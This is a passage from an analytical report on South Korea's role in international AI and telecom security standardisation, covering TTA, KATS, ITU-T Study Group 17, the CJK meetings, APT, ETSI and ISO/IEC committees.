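Under ITU's rules, a study group proposing a new Question must reach consensus that its purpose is clear and that it overlaps little with other work. Normally, at least four members must also promise support, for example by writing contributions or providing editors. TSAG then reviews the proposal. Its review of Question 16 was due in January 2026, and the study group set up the Question in April, earlier than the ministry had expected. DigitalToday reports that the final scope reflected Korean proposals, including physical AI security.

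The next meeting ran from 1 to 10 June 2026 in Geneva. Korea sent 59 of the 477 experts, including staff from KT, Hyundai Motor and several security companies. The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea Secures Leadership in International Standards for AI and 6G Security* distinguishes Korea's new projects, which have only been approved for writing to start, from drafts and finished standards. The table lists the Korean texts by stage.

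| Stage | December 2025 | June 2026 | AI texts named in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| New work items | 13 | 14 | Security frameworks for physical AI and for connected devices that use multimodal AI; identity management for AI agents |
| Preliminary adoption | 13 | 7 | Security requirements for AI systems |
| Finished standards | 1 | 6 | None |
| Finished technical reports | 1 | 2 | None |

The ministry's term "preliminary adoption" seems to mean that a study group has determined a draft or consented to it. Comments or opposition can still delay the text after that. The two finished standards the ministry named in June deal with software supply chains and with digital collection services that use distributed ledgers, the shared records behind blockchains. So the meeting started new AI projects and advanced one AI text, but there is no evidence that it finished a Korean AI standard.

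The Korean supply-chain text reached preliminary adoption in December 2025 and final approval in June 2026. At the same pace, the AI security requirements could be ready around the end of 2026, although Korea had already led work on them for years before June.

Neither newspaper mentions TTA in its report on the June meeting. They credit the ministry and the experts it sent, though TTA may well have helped prepare the delegation.

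### PG507, and bringing ITU-T texts home

TTA's most direct link to this work is PG507, a project group for AI security that it set up in 2026. According to DigitalToday's *TTA sets up dedicated project group for AI security standardisation*, the group covers security for AI systems, privacy, methods for evaluating security, generative AI and AI agents. It is concerned with threats such as model theft and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material a model reads.

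Much of PG507's scope overlaps with Question 16. Both cover the security of AI systems and generative models, and Korea wanted the Question to cover AI agents as well. PG507 is therefore a sensible place for Korean companies to agree on a draft before taking it to Study Group 17. TTA's chairman, Seung-hyun Son, hopes the group will help get Korean technology into international standards. But a TTA standard has no special standing at ITU-T. The draft would still have to go through the Korea ITU committee or a sector member, and there is no record of any PG507 text doing so. PG507 also adds to the risk that TTA's groups will duplicate each other's work, since PG1005 already covers basic AI technology.

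Korean bodies such as TTA can also adopt an international standard domestically as an "English-text standard", which leaves some or all of it in English. This saves translation work and lets them publish the standard sooner. The Korean version may add to the original or change it.

ETRI's staff appraisals treat such adoptions as involving little original work. In 2021, an English-text standard with important changes earned its author 2 points, and one with only general changes earned 1. A text could count as an original Korean standard only if it took no more than 60 per cent of its content from any single international standard.

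For example, an English-text TTA version of ITU-T Y.3531, which covers machine learning offered as a cloud service, would let a Korean cloud provider cite a TTA standard in a contract while meeting the same requirements as a competitor abroad. Because ITU-T Recommendations are free, the benefit would come from the version's domestic status and any Korean additions. Whether TTA has adopted Y.3531, and in what form, is unconfirmed. Adoption would not change the Recommendation itself, and a Korean proposal to change it would have to go back to the study group as a contribution.

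### The AI network standards plan

The science ministry and TTA also want to develop standards for AI networks between 2027 and 2031. According to Jeong (정, 2026), in *韓 AI 네트워크 표준 개발 시동...“정부 투자 확대 필요”*, the plan would cost 45 billion won over the five years. It is mainly about networks built to carry AI, though telecom operators also already use AI to run their networks. It covers connections between AI data centres, links to mobile networks, and security for networks that manage themselves. The government would merge scattered projects into one programme and take the results to ITU-T and to 3GPP and O-RAN, two industry bodies that write mobile network specifications.

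When Jeong wrote in June 2026, the funding still depended on a budget review due in July. No result of that review is on record, so the plan should count as a proposal for now.

Jun, Jeong and Lee of TTA had argued for such a programme in their 2025 paper *AI 네트워크 표준화를 통한 미래 경쟁력 강화 전략 연구*. They called for help with experts' travel costs, a national test bed for draft standards, and a strategy committee to reconcile Korean views before international meetings. Some of this would address TTA's weakness at ITU-T, because a funded programme could give ETRI and other sector members a reason to plan their contributions with TTA.

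Jun and colleagues also put China's investment in state 6G research at 580.7 billion won up to 2027, about thirteen times the Korean budget. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure covers research and the Korean one covers standards. They admit that their paper lacks detailed plans for carrying out the strategy and any estimate of what it would achieve.

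## Cooperation with Japan, China and the wider region

Korea needs other countries' support to get a text approved in SC 42 or ITU-T, and regional meetings are one place to seek it. TTA has agreements with standards bodies in Japan, China and Europe, and with the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT). Depending on the agreement, the partners can share drafts, settle on a common position before an international meeting, train experts together or adopt each other's standards. The agreements do not bind a country's vote in SC 42, and a government can still oppose a text at ITU that its own country's standards association helped to write.

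### The China-Japan-Korea meetings

The China-Japan-Korea (CJK) IT Standards Meeting has four members: TTA, the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) and two Japanese bodies, the Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC) and the Association of Radio Industries and Businesses (ARIB). It first met in June 2002. *제13차 한중일 IT 표준협력회의* (위 and 임, 2014), a report by two TTA employees, says that TTA proposed it. TTC's *Global Activity* gives the meeting's purpose as exchanging information and cooperating at ITU "to the extent possible". It doesn't mention ISO or IEC, so SC 42 lies outside the stated purpose.

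A joint proposal to ITU usually begins in a working group. In April 2014, the CJK security group met in Busan to prepare for the September meeting of ITU-T Study Group 17. Korea suggested two new subjects, user authentication and guidance on countering text-message fraud. Japan and China supported both, and the group planned to discuss detailed contributions at its next meeting.

The CJK plenary can also approve a document before it goes to ITU, which gives the document more weight. In 2013 the wireless power group asked the plenary to endorse its technical report. The plenary had never done this for any group, so the members first had to write the rules for this procedure. They approved the report in 2014 and planned to send it to ITU and APT.

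The members changed their memorandum the same year so that each could adopt the others' standards. TTA had proposed this in 2013, but the Chinese and Japanese bodies asked for more time. Over nine conference calls, the heads of delegation then compared their procedures and discussed problems such as how to handle patent information.

The meetings have since become smaller and less frequent. TTC's *CJK IT Standards Meeting* lists 17 plenaries up to October 2018 and then none until July 2024, when CCSA hosted one in Dunhuang. The Busan plenary in 2014 had 102 participants, the Dunhuang plenary had 32, and the latest, which TTA hosted in Seoul in November 2025, had 36. Half of those 36 came from TTA and five from Japan, according to ARIB's *日中韓情報通信標準化会議 第 19 回(CJK-19)の概要* (2025). The next plenary will be in Japan in 2027.

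The table shows the groups as the Seoul plenary left them. None is devoted to AI.

| Group | Subject | Position after November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IMT | Mobile networks, including 6G | Active |
| Information Security | Security, including AI and blockchain | Active; reported joint contributions to Study Group 17 |
| Wireless Power Transmission | Charging without cables | Active |
| Network Service Architecture | Design of networks and services | Closed after several years without activity |
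| Intelligent transport (ad hoc) | Connected vehicles and roads | Inactive for the past year; extended by 18 months |
| Media (ad hoc) | Audio and video coding | New; TTA wanted a full working group, but CCSA had no experts to send and ARIB no interested members |
| TACT | The meeting's own administration | Continues |

### Joint work on AI

The last two plenaries both discussed AI. ARIB's *The 18th IT Standards Meeting of CJK in Dunhuang* (2024) reports that AI was the only subject of the strategy session in Dunhuang, where each body explained its own approach. *CCSA Held the 18th China-Japan-ROK ICT Standards Meeting*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, adds that all the participants considered "safe and credible governance of AI" important and discussed how industry could put it into practice. Neither account mentions a joint draft.

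The session in Seoul covered AI alongside 6G, the metaverse and quantum technology. CCSA described China's strategy for AI standards and its eight working groups, which cover subjects such as data, models and security. TTA presented its certification scheme for trustworthy AI and its ideas on physical AI. The participants agreed to continue the discussion.

The security group came closest to joint work. Its report in Seoul covered AI security, blockchain and joint contributions to Study Group 17, but ARIB does not say what the contributions were about, so they may not have concerned AI. No joint CJK text on AI trustworthiness is on record, and participants seem only to have exchanged information on the subject at the plenaries.

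However, a Korean and a Chinese organization have written about AI security together without going through CJK. In March 2025, Soonchunhyang University and the Chinese phone maker Vivo jointly submitted *Proposal of new text on security requirements for draft Recommendation X.sr-ai* (2025) to Study Group 17. ITU lists only the university and the company as its source. The draft concerns security requirements for AI systems, so it is probably the Korean-led text that reached preliminary adoption in June 2026. A researcher who wants Chinese support at ITU-T may get it sooner by finding a Chinese co-author than by waiting for a CJK plenary.

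Cooperation is closer in the mobile group. Its January 2026 meeting drew 65 people, almost twice as many as the plenary two months earlier. According to ARIB's *The 75th IMT Working Group Meeting of CJK in Busan, South Korea* (2026), participants reviewed preparations for an ITU meeting in February and discussed possible joint contributions on how ITU should evaluate candidate technologies for 6G. The group had already discussed AI as a possible performance requirement for 6G in August 2024. A joint position on AI could therefore come from this group first, though it would cover the capabilities of networks rather than the trustworthiness of AI systems.

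A similarly named event, the AI-CJK Forum, took place in Seoul in July 2026. WeGO (2026), an association of city governments, reports that the forum brought together AI standards experts from China, Japan and Korea, as well as representatives of SC 42's Working Group 4, which deals with uses of AI. This gave the forum a more direct connection to SC 42 than the CJK plenaries have. WeGO does not name the organizer or mention a joint text, and nothing links the forum to TTA.

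### TTC, and the missing agreement with CCSA

TTA's separate link with TTC is mainly about training. TTA's head, Son, recalled in a message for TTC's fortieth anniversary that the two had renewed their memorandum in late 2024, 35 years after first signing it. In February 2025 a TTC delegation visited Seoul for interviews on how each side trains standards experts. *A Study on the Global ICT Standardization Network Activities in 2025*, by Lee, Kim and Cha of TTA, reports that TTA relies on courses and practical training, while TTC wants companies to make standards work a recognized profession with its own staff.

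Bak and colleagues report that 1,332 people completed TTA's 25 courses in 2024. TTA then chose some of the best to attend international meetings and paired each with an experienced delegate, who coached them before, during and after the meeting. But a course cannot keep engineers in standards work if their employers see it as a distraction, and TTC's approach deals with that problem. Keeping engineers matters for SC 42, where Korea depends on very few people.

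TTA and TTC see their methods as complementary. They are considering joint courses and case study exchanges, and Son says that a joint training programme has begun. Lee and colleagues write that the two organisations plan to extend their cooperation to AI, quantum technology and the metaverse, but give no date or project for AI. There is no record of joint AI work under the memorandum.

There is no known equivalent agreement between TTA and CCSA. Lee and colleagues do not mention one, but their paper covers only TTC, ETSI and APT, so the omission is weak evidence that none exists. The CJK memorandum is the only documented agreement between TTA and CCSA.

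### APT and ETSI

In September 2025 TTA signed a letter of intent with APT, an intergovernmental organization with 38 member states. The two plan to develop courses and teaching materials, share good practices and exchange experts. They want to focus on the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, which have few people to send to standards meetings. The letter contains no commitment to produce AI standards. It might help Korea indirectly, since people who train with TTA may later represent their countries at ITU, but they would not have to support Korean proposals.

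Nor does the letter cover APT's work on regional proposals to ITU, such as the one on AI safety at the 2024 assembly.

TTA and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) have cooperated since 1992 and renewed their agreement in March 2025. The agreement allows each body to adopt the other's texts. ETSI (2025) calls it "one of a kind" for this reason, but TTA and the other CJK members have had a similar right among themselves since 2014.

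TTA has made more documented use of its partnership with the European standards body ETSI. ETSI reports that TTA has adopted numerous ETSI standards since 2005 but gives no example of ETSI adopting a TTA text, so adoption may have been mostly one way. ETSI lists AI among the areas for future cooperation, and adopting a European text on AI could help Korean exporters much as a TTA version of an ITU-T text would.

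The agreement also covers joint research. Korea became an associate member of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, in January 2025, and TTA hopes to join European projects as ETSI's partner. That could involve TTA in research before drafting of a standard begins, which neither the CJK memorandum nor the letter with APT offers.

### A shared post in SC 6

In April 2026, SC 6 created an advisory group in Seoul with one convenor from Korea and one from China, the clearest case of the two countries sharing a post on AI. The Korean convenor is Seong-Ho Jeong of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, according to Financial News.

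The group is to set the direction for SC 6's standards on AI-based communication, examine how the technologies are connected and look for gaps in existing standards. According to DigitalToday, it is also expected to draw up a roadmap. The group advises SC 6 on what to standardize, so any standard would still need a project and the usual votes.

ETRI calls the group AG-AICN, for AI-based communication and networking. The press calls it AG-AI, which makes it sound broader than it is. The group is outside SC 42 and deals with how systems communicate. For example, it might consider how robots should exchange data, but a method for testing those robots' AI for bias would belong in SC 42. Neither newspaper credits TTA with the proposal or the post.

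SC 6 was due to meet again in Takamatsu, Japan, from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The advisory group has no output on record yet.

### KATS's partners for SC 42

KATS's own regional links matter more for SC 42 because its partners include bodies that vote there. Its main link with Japan and China is the Northeast Asia Standards Cooperation Forum, where it meets the Japanese Industrial Standards Committee and the Standardization Administration of China. In July 2026 the forum had 30 working groups, on subjects from nuclear energy to fine ceramics, but none on AI. Korea proposed one on "Multi-Agent and Collaborative AI", according to the NEAS Forum's *The 24th Northeast Asia Standards Cooperation Forum Resolutions* (2026).

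Votes were due by 15 September, but the result is not on record. Approval was far from certain. NEAS Forum's *The 23rd Northeast Asia Standards Cooperation Forum Resolutions* (2025) lists 15 proposals for new groups, none of which appears as a separate group in the 2026 list.

KATS has made a more specific plan for SC 42 with countries further away. On 11 June 2026 it signed a memorandum with the standards bodies of Singapore, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Jhoo (2026) reports in *5 nations sign AI alliance pact to shape global tech rules* that the five bodies will write technical reports and guidance together, try out standards in fields such as manufacturing and health care, and submit joint drafts to SC 42. The five could in principle supply all the commitments of work that a new SC 42 project needs, but not the majority vote it also requires. Japan, China and TTA are not part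 of the pact.

### Rivalry between technology blocs

Bak and colleagues write that the world is dividing into technology blocs. They cite US efforts to separate American technology from China's, China's plan to become a leading power in standards by 2030, EU laws that extend European rules abroad, and Japan's economic security legislation. They think Korea should respond by getting its own technology into standards early. Their account is a reasonable description of government policy, but they give no example of a standard that succeeded or failed because of that policy.

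Korea and China share the SC 6 post, and experts from the two countries wrote the Soonchunhyang–Vivo contribution on AI security together. The communications ministries of Korea, China and Japan also met in Suzhou in April 2025 and agreed to continue their exchanges, according to MIC's *Results of Seventh Meeting of Japanese, Chinese, and Korean Information and Communications* (2025). However, when APT members discussed ITU's general AI resolution in spring 2026, Korea and Japan opposed the update that China wanted.

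These few cases suggest that cooperation is easier on a defined technical task than on how far ITU's role in AI should extend. The long gap between CJK plenaries is weaker evidence of rivalry, because part of it fell during the pandemic and the security group was still meeting in January 2020.

KATS's five-country pact is not clearly aligned with either the United States or China, and neither is a member. KATS president Kim Dae-ja presented it as a way for more countries to be heard in a field that those two dominate. If their rivalry gets worse, Korea may depend more on partners like these in SC 42, and KATS, not TTA, is responsible for the agreements that would then matter most.
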